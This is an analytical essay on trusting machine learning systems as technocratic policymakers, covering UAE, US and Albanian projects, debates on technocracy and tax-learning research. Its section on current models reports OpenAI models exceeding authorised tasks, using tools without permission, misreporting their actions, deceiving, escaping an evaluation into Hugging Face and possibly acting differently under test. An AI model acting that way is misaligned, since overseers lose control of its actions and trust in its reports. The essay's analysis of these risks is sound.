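# Can machine learning systems be trusted as technocratic decision-makers in public policy?

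## Technocrats, learned systems and their use in government

Technocracy is government by experts. The word combines the Greek terms for skill and rule, and the American engineer William H. Smyth is usually credited with giving it its modern meaning in a series of articles in 1919. In the strong sense, experts decide in every field of government, and their authority rests on their knowledge rather than on votes. No country works entirely like this. In the weak sense, elected politicians set the goals, and technocrats are the officials who use their expertise to decide how to reach them.

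The standard example of technocratic decision-making is the central bank. A parliament or a treaty sets the goal, usually stable prices and sometimes high employment as well. A committee of economists and bankers then sets the interest rate as it judges best, without needing a minister's approval. This is called delegation, in which an elected body lets an agency, an official or, lately, a computer system decide in its place. It works best where people broadly agree on the goal, progress can be measured, and the evidence about cause and effect is good. Critics answer that the experts' neutrality is partly a pretence. Several times a year, a rate committee in practice decides how much unemployment a country should put up with to bring inflation down, which is not a technical matter.

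Many technocrats advise but cannot make decisions. They influence policy by choosing which options to present to a minister and how to describe them. Machine learning systems now do some of this work, and several governments plan to have them do much more, including making some decisions.

### The technocrat's problem

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the technocrat's task its usual form in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). He distinguished a government's targets, such as employment and prices, from the instruments it controls, such as tax rates. The economist uses a model of the economy to work backwards from the desired targets to the instrument settings that would produce them. Under what became known as Tinbergen's rule, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets to hit them all exactly.

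Governments often have too few instruments, so later economists replaced the fixed targets with a quantity to make as large as possible. In general form:

choose x to maximise W(y), where y = f(x) and x lies in C.

Here x stands for the instruments and y for the outcomes. The function f is the model of society, which gives the outcomes of each choice of instruments. W is the objective, the quantity the technocrat tries to maximize; when it combines the wellbeing of many people into one number, economists call it a social welfare function. C is the set of choices that satisfy constraints such as the budget, the law and the agency's mandate.

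A simple example shows that the political choice lies in how W weights the central bank's goals. Suppose inflation is 4 per cent, the bank wants 2, and in its model each percentage point added to the interest rate takes half a point off inflation and adds half a point to unemployment. With only the interest rate to adjust, the bank cannot lower inflation without raising unemployment. If W penalises only the squared miss on inflation, the best move is to raise the rate by four points. If W gives the squared rise in unemployment equal weight, the best move is two points, which leaves inflation at 3 per cent and adds a point of unemployment. If W weights unemployment three times as heavily as inflation, the best move is one point.

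The economics is identical in all three cases. The two-point rise is calculated from equal weights, and choosing those weights is a political decision. Central bank laws seldom state such weights as numbers, so the experts often choose them as well as doing the calculation. Unlike a weight, a constraint limits the choice whatever the value of W. If the law capped the rise at a point and a half, the bank would have to stop there. The model may also be wrong. If a one-point rise in the interest rate really lowers inflation by only a quarter of a point, the two-point rise leaves inflation at 3.5 per cent, even though the arithmetic was correct.

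### How a system learns, and three kinds that matter here

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience, not from hand-written rules. A benefits office that programs a computer to pay a fixed sum to everyone below a certain income has written a rule by hand. To build a learned system instead, its engineers would start with a flexible formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They would run past cases through the formula, compare each output with the recorded result, and have the computer adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the formula would fit those cases. The engineers would then test it on cases they had held back, because a system can fit its training cases perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

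The simplest kind of learned system in government use is the risk score, an estimate of how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. A tax office might train a model on several years of audits to predict whether auditors will find unpaid tax, based on a firm's sector, turnover and filing history. For a new firm, the model outputs a number such as 0.08 or 0.6. An official still has to decide that every firm above 0.5 gets a visit, and a different threshold would send inspectors to different firms. In the formula, a risk score supplies a small part of f and, at least formally, leaves W and x to the officials.

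In reinforcement learning, programmers build a simulated economy or epidemic, which serves as f, and write W into the software as a numerical reward. The system tries an action, receives its reward, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. After perhaps millions of rounds, it has a decision rule that maps situations to actions, such as which tax rates to set for a given pattern of incomes. (Computer scientists call this rule a "policy", but here the word always means public policy.) Of all learned systems, these come closest to Tinbergen's scheme, because someone has had to write down every part of the scheme.

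Language models are the newest type of learned system and the one governments are now spending money on. Developers train them to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then train them further on examples and ratings of good answers. The trained models can summarise a statute, compare the housing laws of six countries or draft a regulation. As an adviser, a model produces text for an official to read. It can also act as an agent, working in a loop with other software: it picks a step, carries it out by querying a database or sending a form, takes in the result and picks the next step. The industry calls this "agentic AI". The agent's goal is stated in ordinary words ("deal with these applications quickly and fairly") rather than as a formula for W. Most of the constraints are also stated in words, and how the model interprets all of these instructions depends on its training.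 The model also has no separate f that an economist could inspect.

### What governments have announced and what they run

The United Arab Emirates has made the most sweeping announcement. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), published by the state news agency, WAM. Nearly everything known about the programme is therefore the government's own account. A vice president oversees the plan, and the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, chairs its taskforce.

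The tools in use so far are more modest. The government launched its first four agents on 20 May, and WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes most of them as help for staff. One supports procurement teams, another finds information for the employees who answer the public, and a third manages IT services and assists technicians. The fourth checks data and reviews returns in tax audits, where the agent's work is harder to separate from the auditor's. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) reports that Al Gergawi said the same day that his own ministry was running about 140 agentic assistants, but it doesn't describe what they do. According to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report of September based on a WAM text, the first phase of the wider project was spent training staff, assessing services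 and picking priorities, and only some of the ministries' proposals were to move to implementation in the next phase. Mira, an assistant through which the public will ask for government services, opens in March 2027.

As part of the programme, the cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September, made up of 32 specialised advisers that estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal put to ministers and make recommendations. This closely matches the idea of the technocrat as adviser. The cabinet also approved a second system, whose role is less clear. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) describes it as a system to issue cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI. It might only draft and circulate what ministers have already decided, or it might do much more, and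 the report does not explain the framework. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), Mohammed Alketbi, a specialist in agentic AI on a national training programme, stressed that the technology would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability, but his assurance, though welcome, is not binding.

The headline target has also become vaguer. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November as moving half of all operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". This may be loose drafting rather than a retreat. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that two days later the crown prince of Dubai named 17 companies and institutions as partners and spoke again of transforming half of government "through Agentic AI". The wording still matters because it affects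 what counts towards the target. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent was within reach if it included services where AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought full autonomy in complex areas would be much harder. The government could therefore meet its target whether officials still make every decision or software makes half of them. Neither the April announcement nor the November strategy, as WAM reported them, lists the decisions that an agent may take with no official involved.

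In practice, the ministries probably settle that. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) describes a framework of 18 May under which each federal body has a team for the project, led by its own minister or head. The April announcement had already tied these officials' performance reviews to how well and how fast they adopt the technology. A minister who concludes that a service needs a human decision therefore has a personal reason to automate it anyway.

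Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, criticized this weakness directly. They wrote that speed of adoption is "a vendor's metric" and called the whole plan reckless. They also warned that an agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's harms one. They took the April announcement literally, and the tools launched since then are more limited than the ones they feared. Some of their precedents, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, used a fixed formula rather than a learned system. But their point about incentives holds whichever version of the target the government pursues.

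The best-documented American project is the "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led unofficially in 2025, built it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Nathan Sanders described the tool in *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay in Schneier on Security, and noted similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress. They sharply criticized DOGE's promise to replace agency staff with software, and saw little savings and few successful examples. Both are open critics of the administration and their account is a year old, so it is better evidence of what DOGE intended than of what agencies use in late 2026.

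By law, the agency, not the tool, decides whether to repeal a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish the proposed repeal, take comments and give reasons, and a court can strike the repeal down. The volume of rules puts some strain on that safeguard. At five minutes each, reading 100,000 rules would take one person about four working years. A team could manage it, but five minutes is not long for reading a regulation. Schneier and Sanders raise a separate objection about neutrality. Ireland has used people to clean up its old statutes in a non-partisan way, and a language model could in principle help with the same job. The American sponsors, however, openly wanted deregulation. Their tool was built to find rules to cut, so it would be a mistake to call its output neutral analysis.

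Albania made the boldest claim for such a system. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an animated character with a synthetic voice, as a minister who would manage and award all public tenders. The government disclosed nothing about human oversight, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek report from the days of the announcement. Diella was already the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. Its ministerial role soon shrank. Diella would not handle procurement alone, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, and by early 2026 Rama was saying that his government delegated only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a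 Romanian retelling of a report in El País. By Rama's account, then, people still decide who wins a contract, and Diella's role is advisory.

### Three questions in one

Whether machine learning systems should be trusted depends on what they are trusted to do. Trust here involves three separate questions, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others.

One is competence, or whether the system forecasts well (f in the formula) and finds good choices (the search for x). Ordinary evidence can help assess this, such as forecasts checked against outcomes, error rates, and comparisons with the officials who did the job before. The Emirati strategy has a target of this sort, a 90 per cent improvement in the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs, though its meaning is unclear without a baseline.

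Trust also depends on whether the system keeps to the goals and limits it was given. A purchasing agent might be told to get the lowest prices and to obey procurement law, which requires an open tender above a certain sum. It could split a large order into small ones that each fall below the threshold. The prices might be excellent, and a test that measured only prices would rate the agent highly, but the agent would have defeated the purpose of the rule. Human officials also split orders, often to favour a friend, and Rama's case for Diella was that software has no friends or cousins. That is true, but people still operate the software. Within months, anti-corruption prosecutors had placed the director of the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that, as Digi24 reported, includes allegations of rigged public tenders. The allegations concern people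 and not the program, but even a system that follows its instructions can work against the public interest if the people who write them are corrupt.

The last question is whether a learned system is entitled to decide at all. Even a brilliant and scrupulous central banker has no right to set income tax, because no parliament has given her that power. Her authority over interest rates comes from a statute, an appointment and a fixed term, and she can be called before a committee to explain herself. A learned system holds no office and cannot answer for its decisions, so any authority it has must come from people who hold office and can be held to account. Albania's opposition put the difficulty crudely when it asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or assisted a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

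A believer in strong technocracy would say that answering the first question also answers this last one, since those who know best ought to decide. Most democrats reject that argument for human experts, and it is hard to see why they should accept it for software. The question also matters more for some jobs than for others, because an adviser that ranks six options for a minister needs far less authority than an agent that can stop a family's benefits.

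## The argument that a learned system is a kind of technocrat

Critics of technocracy have studied for decades how experts go wrong. If a learned system is a kind of technocrat, much of what they found applies to it too, and a government can learn from the old mistakes before it automates them. The argument has five steps:

1. A technocrat takes an objective that others have set and looks for the choice that does best on it within the constraints.
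2. A learned system does the same.
3. Technocracy fails in known ways, above all when the aims behind the objective conflict or when the expert's model of society is wrong.
4. These failures come from the method, whoever or whatever applies it.
5. Learned systems will therefore fail in the same ways, and they will do so faster and on a larger scale, because one system can decide thousands of cases before anyone has checked the first.

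The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which is easy to overlook. If experts failed mostly because they were vain or afraid for their jobs, software might do better.

The economist Diane Coyle has come close to making the whole argument. In a 2021 column republished by interest.co.nz, she counted machine learning among the "technocratic decision procedures" that governments increasingly rely on in policing, criminal justice and welfare. Her main worry was the effect on political compromise. People who disagree about the purpose of a law can often agree on its wording, as long as nobody makes them state the purpose. Coyle calls this constructive ambiguity, and a machine learning system removes it because the system needs a stated objective.

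Coyle gave an example in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, an essay for the Brookings Institution. Suppose a government offers emergency loans to businesses, and one minister wants to save jobs while another wants the money back. They can agree on criteria for the loans without resolving their disagreement, but to automate the decision, she wrote, someone has to choose jobs, repayments or a mixture. (She traced the failure of Britain's pandemic exam-grading algorithm to a similar conflict.) A programmer could, however, write the agreed criteria into ordinary software without resolving the ministers' disagreement. A system that has to learn which applicants are best needs a definition of "best", so Coyle's argument is stronger against learned systems than against computers in general.

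Coyle also limited the argument's scope. An explicit objective does little harm when interests align, as when a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud, or a doctor and her patient both want the right diagnosis. But most public policy involves competing interests. The other failure in the third premise is a wrong model. On this, Coyle noticed that researchers are usually careful about the uncertainty in their data, but that false certainty grows as the numbers get closer to politicians.

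### Working at the edge of the rules

In *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), the philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a related comparison between learned systems and companies. Both try to maximise something, such as reward or profit, within limits. LaCroix and Bengio argued that anything of this kind tends to end up exactly at one of its limits. In the simplest class of problems, where the objective and the constraints are all linear, a theorem shows that if there is a best solution, there is always one at a corner where constraints meet.

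In other problems, whether the best choice lies at a limit depends on the objective. The central bank whose law caps a rate rise at a point and a half is again an example. If it weights inflation and unemployment equally, the best rise is two points, so it stops at the cap. If it gives unemployment more weight, the best rise is only one point and the cap makes no difference. LaCroix and Bengio accept that the best choice can lie well inside the limits, but they think companies are usually at a limit. They test this by asking whether a company would make more money if some law disappeared. If it would, that law is limiting the company's profit, and the amount companies spend on lobbying suggests that this is often the case.

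Laws are never drawn perfectly, so it matters how close to the legal limit a company operates. If the limit is slightly too lax, a company well within it does little harm, while a company right at it does harm at once. The purchasing agent that splits a large order to stay below the tender threshold is operating right at the limit.

LaCroix and Bengio's remedy is to rely less on precise rules. Early AI researchers tried to write down experts' knowledge as explicit rules, which worked poorly for tasks such as recognising images. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple adjustable units, did far better because nobody had to put the knowledge into words. The number of simple rules needed to replace such a network can grow exponentially with the number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio argue that people also recognise good conduct more easily than they can define it, so they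 suggest giving civil servants broad principles and letting them use their judgement, as judges do. They admit that strict rules make decisions more consistent and less open to corruption, and they hope that more transparency would make up for losing those benefits.

Coyle is right that learned systems need a precise objective, and LaCroix and Bengio are right to admire them for managing without precise instructions. The two claims seem to conflict, but they apply to different stages. Engineers training a translation system give it an exact quantity to minimise, its error on a set of examples, but the system learns how to translate from the examples themselves. This works because competent translators mostly agree on what a good translation looks like. Citizens agree much less on what a fair benefits decision looks like. Training a system on past decisions would spare a government from writing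 down its objective, but the system would learn the preferences of whoever made those decisions, so the political choice would remain and be harder to find.

### Weyl, Alexander and the record of technocracy

Glen Weyl, an economist who designs auctions and voting systems, argued with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, about whether technocracy fails in known ways. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defined technocracy as the view that most of government should be left to experts chosen for their training in formal methods, with the public judging only the final results. His central claim was that every formal system has blind spots its designers cannot foresee.

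Weyl argues that a model has to leave things out, or it would be as complicated as the world and useless. The people who build it are a small group with similar training and similar lives, so they tend to leave out things that people like them never encounter. Outsiders could often point out the gap, but they would do it in ordinary language, and the system accepts only votes, prices, clicks or survey answers. If the public may judge only the results, people discover the mistake after the damage is done. Weyl adds that experts communicate with one another by writing papers and arguing in seminars rather than through likes and votes, which suggests that they know how little a formal signal can convey.

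His historical cases vary in value. Brasília, built from nothing in the mid-twentieth century, looked magnificent from above but was unpleasant to live in because its planners had paid little attention to how people use a street. He describes a more frightening failure in the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s. In his account, the leadership believed that nationalists were faking the reports of hunger and punished the people who sent them, so fewer warnings came. But historians dispute whether Stalin intended the deaths, and if he did, the famine was a crime and we can learn little from it about blind spots.

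Weyl applied this argument to AI alignment research, which tries to make sure that powerful AI systems pursue good goals. He saw a narrow group trying to write down its own idea of the good, and compared the project to asking how to make a brilliant dictator benevolent, when he would rather not have a dictator. He also wanted designers to give up some performance to make systems legible, meaning that outsiders can understand them well enough to criticise and change them.

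Alexander replied in 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He agreed that experts have blind spots but denied that a few famous disasters prove much. He argued that compulsory vaccination, court-ordered school desegregation, the American interstate highways and the coronavirus lockdowns could be described in the same hostile terms, as plans that a confident elite forced on a protesting public. On climate change, American politicians overruled the experts and their models, and he plainly didn't think the result was better. Alexander also complained that the people Weyl criticized as technocrats didn't fit Weyl's own definition. Robert Moses, who drove expressways through New York, had no training in planning, and Brasília's architect never tested his design against an alternative.

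Alexander split "technocracy" into five separate choices. A scheme can be planned or grow by itself, and it can follow a fixed procedure or somebody's judgement. It can operate under an autocrat or a democracy, rely on expert or popular opinion, and consult the people it affects or not. A government that adopts a risk score has chosen procedure over judgement, at least in part, but it hasn't yet made the other four choices. It can still put the score to a vote in parliament and ask benefit claimants what the designers have missed.

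Alexander defended fixed procedures because they limit people's discretion. An algorithm that divides a state into compact voting districts might slightly favour one party, but much less than that party's own mapmakers would, and anyone can inspect it. He also cited research in which a formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who had the formula usually still did worse than the formula alone. This is a problem for the argument's fourth step, because some of the failures of expert government come from the experts, and a procedure can correct those failures.

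In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had known too little about Alexander's "rationalist" community when he attacked it. He said that he designs formal mechanisms for a living and had meant the essay partly as self-criticism. He then contested two of the counterexamples. He argued that judges did not originate desegregation, which followed decades of activism by the communities concerned. Taiwan, which he thought had handled the coronavirus best, had relied on its digital minister, Audrey Tang, who had turned away from Silicon Valley's technocratic outlook. He did not answer the counterexamples of vaccination, highways or the climate. His deeper objection was that people call their own method a "mechanism" to claim that it is uniquely unbiased, and so avoid justifying themselves to anyone who thinks differently.

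Alexander's argument about technocracy's record is stronger than Weyl's. One country's success can't settle the case for or against lockdowns, and Taiwan had plenty of health experts too. The third premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that technocracy fails under some conditions and succeeds under others. Weyl's point about desegregation suggests one condition for success, which is that people outside the expert class can make themselves heard before the decision.

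But Alexander's defence of procedures doesn't apply to most modern learned systems. His districting algorithm is short enough for a critic to check, while a neural network with billions of parameters is not. Coyle notes that larger and more complex models generally perform better and are harder to understand. A government that buys the best-performing system may therefore lose the openness that made a fixed procedure worth trusting.

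### Where the comparison breaks

LaCroix and Bengio listed the ways in which learned systems resemble economic agents but, as they acknowledged, none of the ways in which the two differ. A comparison of learned systems with technocrats needs to cover the differences as well as the similarities.

A human technocrat can question the goal. A central banker who thinks her inflation target is ruinous can tell a parliamentary committee, and if she resigns over it, the newspapers will ask why. A government can dismiss her for incompetence, and people harmed by an agency's decision can often take it to court. Each of these gives a country a chance to discover that an objective is wrong. A system that scores the risk of unpaid tax will keep doing so however absurd the tax law becomes. A language model may object to an instruction, but only because its developer trained it to object to that kind of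 instruction, and the developer doesn't answer to the parliament. An agency can switch a system off, but that prospect doesn't make the system more careful, as the threat of dismissal can with an official.

These differences strengthen the argument's conclusion, because they make a learned system a technocrat with several safeguards missing. Other differences weaken it. An agency can test a learned system on ten thousand old cases before using it on a live one. It can change one detail in a file, such as the applicant's surname, and see whether the result changes. If an update goes badly, it can restore last month's version. Agencies may not take the trouble to do these things, but they could not do any of them with an official.

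The second premise has a more basic problem, which is that it fits reinforcement learning almost perfectly but language models badly. Developers use optimisation to train a language model, but the quantities they optimise are not the ministry's aim. The ministry states its aim in words, and there is no formula for weighing speed against fairness.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi go further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that a large language model is a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy, rather than an agent. Each of these technologies turns a reality too complicated for anyone to grasp into a simpler version that people can act on, which Farrell and Shalizi call a coarse-graining. Inflation indexes and census categories are also coarse-grainings. In their view, a language model is a coarse-graining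 of an enormous body of human writing and has no more intentions than an inflation index does.

Every coarse-graining discards information, and someone is usually worse off as a result. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders used a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Decades before computers, the owners of the grain elevators exploited the cutoffs between grades by mixing just enough good grain into poor grain to lift the blend into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the trick depended on a technical standard. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar disputes over language models, made harder because nobody can say exactly which information a model has discarded.

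They also think that officials do more than carry out orders, and that people who want to replace them with software miss this. Those people believe that each layer of the bureaucracy garbles a leader's order a little and that AI will carry it out exactly. Officials at the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, also had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed, and the two aims often called for different projects. Officials at every level of such an agency adjust their goals and methods to one another as they work. An official who meets a strange case can also use it to rethink what the rule is for. A trained system applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence, because its training rewarded good results on average and rare cases barely affect an average.

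Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's line that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Taken literally, that is wrong, because the central bank's trade-off has a best answer once someone has chosen the weights. But Farrell and Shalizi are surely right that no calculation can supply the weights. They make no firm predictions, and they concede that a detailed description is bound to be more accurate than a simple argument, though often less useful.

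If Farrell and Shalizi are right, language models will miss unusual cases and give different answers to different people, and officials will learn to manipulate them. Chinese provincial officials already massage the growth figures that Beijing uses to judge them, and Farrell and Shalizi expect them to do the same to documents that a language model will summarise. These would be different problems from the single-minded pursuit of a bad objective, so the original argument fits a system that learns tax rates in a simulated economy much better than it fits the assistants and agents that governments are now buying.

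Farrell and Shalizi may go too far when they state that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers". The description fits a model answering one question, but it is less convincing for an agent that works on a long task with other software, after training that rewarded it for finishing tasks. Such an agent can act much as if it were pursuing a goal at the expense of the limits set on it, as OpenAI found in September 2026.

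### Whether current models keep to a mandate

On 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it also failed to give an accurate account of what it had done. An official who exceeded her powers and then misreported it would lose her job. The company also found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model.

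Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports the company's reason for the decision. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stopping too soon, which OpenAI calls "laziness". But it also sometimes used outside tools and services without permission, even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to keep an agent within its scope and still have it push through obstacles. A government would face this problem every day. An agent told to buy 400 laptops might encounter both a form that won't load and a legal duty to hold an open tender. Both stand in the way of the purchase, and the agent has to recognise that it should get around the first but stop at the second.

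Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own tests and from what its staff told the Wall Street Journal, so outsiders can't check it. It is still fairly good evidence, because a company gains little by inventing a fault in a product it is about to sell. The results also varied between versions. Earlier in September, OpenAI had claimed that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next version was worse. A ministry that has tested and approved one version of a model therefore can't assume that the update will keep to its mandate equally well.

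OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes better spreadsheets and documents that follow the user's directions more closely, but reports no test results for unauthorised actions.

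GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, overstepped its task in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, against about 5 per cent for its predecessor, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report based on one in The Verge. OpenAI had modelled the test on an incident in July, when its agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A rate that would be excellent for one official can also be poor for a whole agency. An agent that handled 200,000 benefit cases a year and overstepped in 1 per cent of them would do so 2,000 times. Agents may overstep less often in ordinary casework than in a test built around a hacking incident, so the true number could be much lower, but nobody has published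 it.

A good adviser should also give the same advice on the same facts, whoever is asking, but language models often don't. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zürich, University College London and elsewhere, compared pairs of political questions that were identical in substance but used different contested terms. Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2 per cent for closed ones. Models also moved towards the user's position when the user stated a political ideology. A minister known to favour lower taxes might therefore get a more encouraging briefing on tax cuts than her opponent would from the same system.

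*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and varied the prompts in five ways. The model's position stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. The paper treats this as substantial consistency, which is generous, since the position changed in the other 45 per cent. Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect, which is a problem for countries such as Switzerland and Belgium, where officials work in several languages. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while the others mostly opposed them. A government that buys a foreign model may therefore get one that favours the political positions of the country where it was made.

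*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which asked models for their stance on politicians' social media posts, found that larger models were no steadier than smaller ones in three of the four model families it compared. DeepSeek was the exception. The researchers could only run fairly small models on their own machines, so the result is only weak evidence about the largest ones. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models told to answer as a centrist gave much the same answers as models given no instructions. This moderate default doesn't prove neutrality, because the centre of a political questionnaire depends on who wrote the questions.

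All four studies measured opinions on political questions, but an official is more likely to ask how much a housing subsidy would cost. Facts constrain that answer more, so the wording of the question probably affects it less. Human advisers also tell ministers what they want to hear, so a fair comparison would ask the advisers the same questions.

A ministry could remove some of the variation by making every office use one approved prompt. But local officials often know things that the centre doesn't, as Farrell and Shalizi point out, and loose instructions leave them room to act on that knowledge. Whoever writes the prompt would also gain a good deal of power. Officials who choose how to describe a minister's options already have such power over one decision at a time, but the prompt's writer would have it over every case the system handles.

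## How a learned system searches for a policy

Researchers have often used income tax to test whether a learned system can find good policies, because economists already have a formula for the best tax in simple cases. In the terms of the technocrat's problem, the tax rates are the instruments (x), the way people work and earn in response is the model of society (f), and a social welfare function (W) scores the result. If a system with no knowledge of economics reaches the formula's answer in a simple economy, its search probably works, and researchers can then try it on economies too complicated for the formula.

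### The Saez formula

The economist Emmanuel Saez published the formula in 2001. It gives the marginal tax rate, which is the tax on the next dollar a person earns, for someone with income z:

T′ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

G is how much the social welfare function values an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. If a government values their money as much as everyone else's, G is 1 and the rate is zero, because moving money from them to others gains nothing. If it cares only about how much revenue it can get from them, G is 0. G is therefore a value judgement, like the central bank's choice of weights.

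The other two symbols stand for facts that someone has to estimate. The shape of the income distribution above z determines a. In the top tax bracket, a is the average income of people in the bracket divided by the difference between that average and the bracket's threshold. If the bracket starts at $100,000 and people in it earn $300,000 on average, a is 300,000 divided by 200,000, or 1.5. A lower a means a larger share of their income lies above the threshold, where a higher rate would apply to it.

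The last symbol, e, is the elasticity of taxable income. It measures how much people reduce their reported income when the government raises their tax rate, whether by working less or by avoiding more tax. If e is 0.25 and the share of each extra dollar that people keep falls by 1 per cent, their taxable income falls by 0.25 per cent.

With a at 1.5, e at 0.25 and G at 0, the top rate is 1 divided by 1.375, or 72.7 per cent. If people respond twice as strongly, so that e is 0.5, the rate drops to 57.1 per cent. If e stays at 0.25 but the government gives some weight to the welfare of high earners and sets G at 0.4, the rate is 61.5 per cent. Two officials who want different top rates may therefore disagree about a fact, a value or both, and one can't tell which from the rates alone. The factual disagreement can be very large. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025),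 a review of this research, puts the range of optimal rates at roughly 20 to 80 per cent, depending on the elasticity the economist assumes.

The formula finds the tax rate at which a further small rise would bring in no more money, here 72.7 per cent. Suppose the government raises that rate by one percentage point. Someone who earns $300,000 pays an extra 1 per cent on the $200,000 above the threshold, which is $2,000. But she now keeps 26.3 cents of each extra dollar instead of 27.3, a fall of about 3.7 per cent. With e at 0.25, she therefore earns about 0.9 per cent less, or $2,750, and the government loses 72.7 per cent of that, also about $2,000. The gain and loss cancel out. The same rise would bring in money if the starting rate were lower and lose money if it were higher.

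The formula holds exactly only in a simple economy where each person makes one decision, how much to work, and that decision has no effect on what anyone else earns. In reality, a builder who works less buys less timber, so the timber merchant's income falls too. People can also move income from one year to another, which a one-year model cannot represent. Economists have tried to add more years to the theory, but the mathematics quickly becomes unmanageable.

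### How the AI Economist learns a tax

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), most of them at the software company Salesforce, used reinforcement learning rather than a formula to look for a good tax. They built a simulation called Gather-Trade-Build, in which four or ten workers on a square grid collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house requires one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes effort, and building takes ten times as much as moving or gathering.

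Each worker is trained to maximise the value of its coins minus its effort, with each further coin worth a little less than the last. The workers start by acting more or less at random, with no programmed roles as builders or merchants. After enough practice, the most skilled workers buy materials and build, while the others gather and sell because that works better for them.

A second learned system, the planner, sets the taxes. At the start of each tax year it chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five points from 0 to 100 per cent, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. The simulation collects the tax at the end of the year and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can observe the workers' incomes, possessions and trades but not their skills. Real tax offices similarly see what people earn but not what they could have earned. The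 planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues measured in two ways. One adds up the workers' wellbeing with weights that shrink as income grows, so that a worker with ten times the coins counts for a tenth as much. The other multiplies total income by a measure of equality.

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. When the planner tries a new schedule, the workers' old behaviour is no longer the best response, and until they adapt, it is a poor guide to how good the schedule is. By the time they adapt, the planner may have changed the schedule again. Early mistakes can also be hard to undo. An unskilled worker that expends a lot of effort and earns almost nothing may learn to stand still permanently.

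Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the difficulties one at a time. The workers first trained in a world without taxes, where the penalty for effort started low and gradually increased. Taxes came next, with a low ceiling that rose over time. At this stage the planner set its rates almost at random, so that the workers would learn a sensible response to many different schedules. The planner then began to optimise its rates, and both sides kept adapting for the rest of a billion steps of training.

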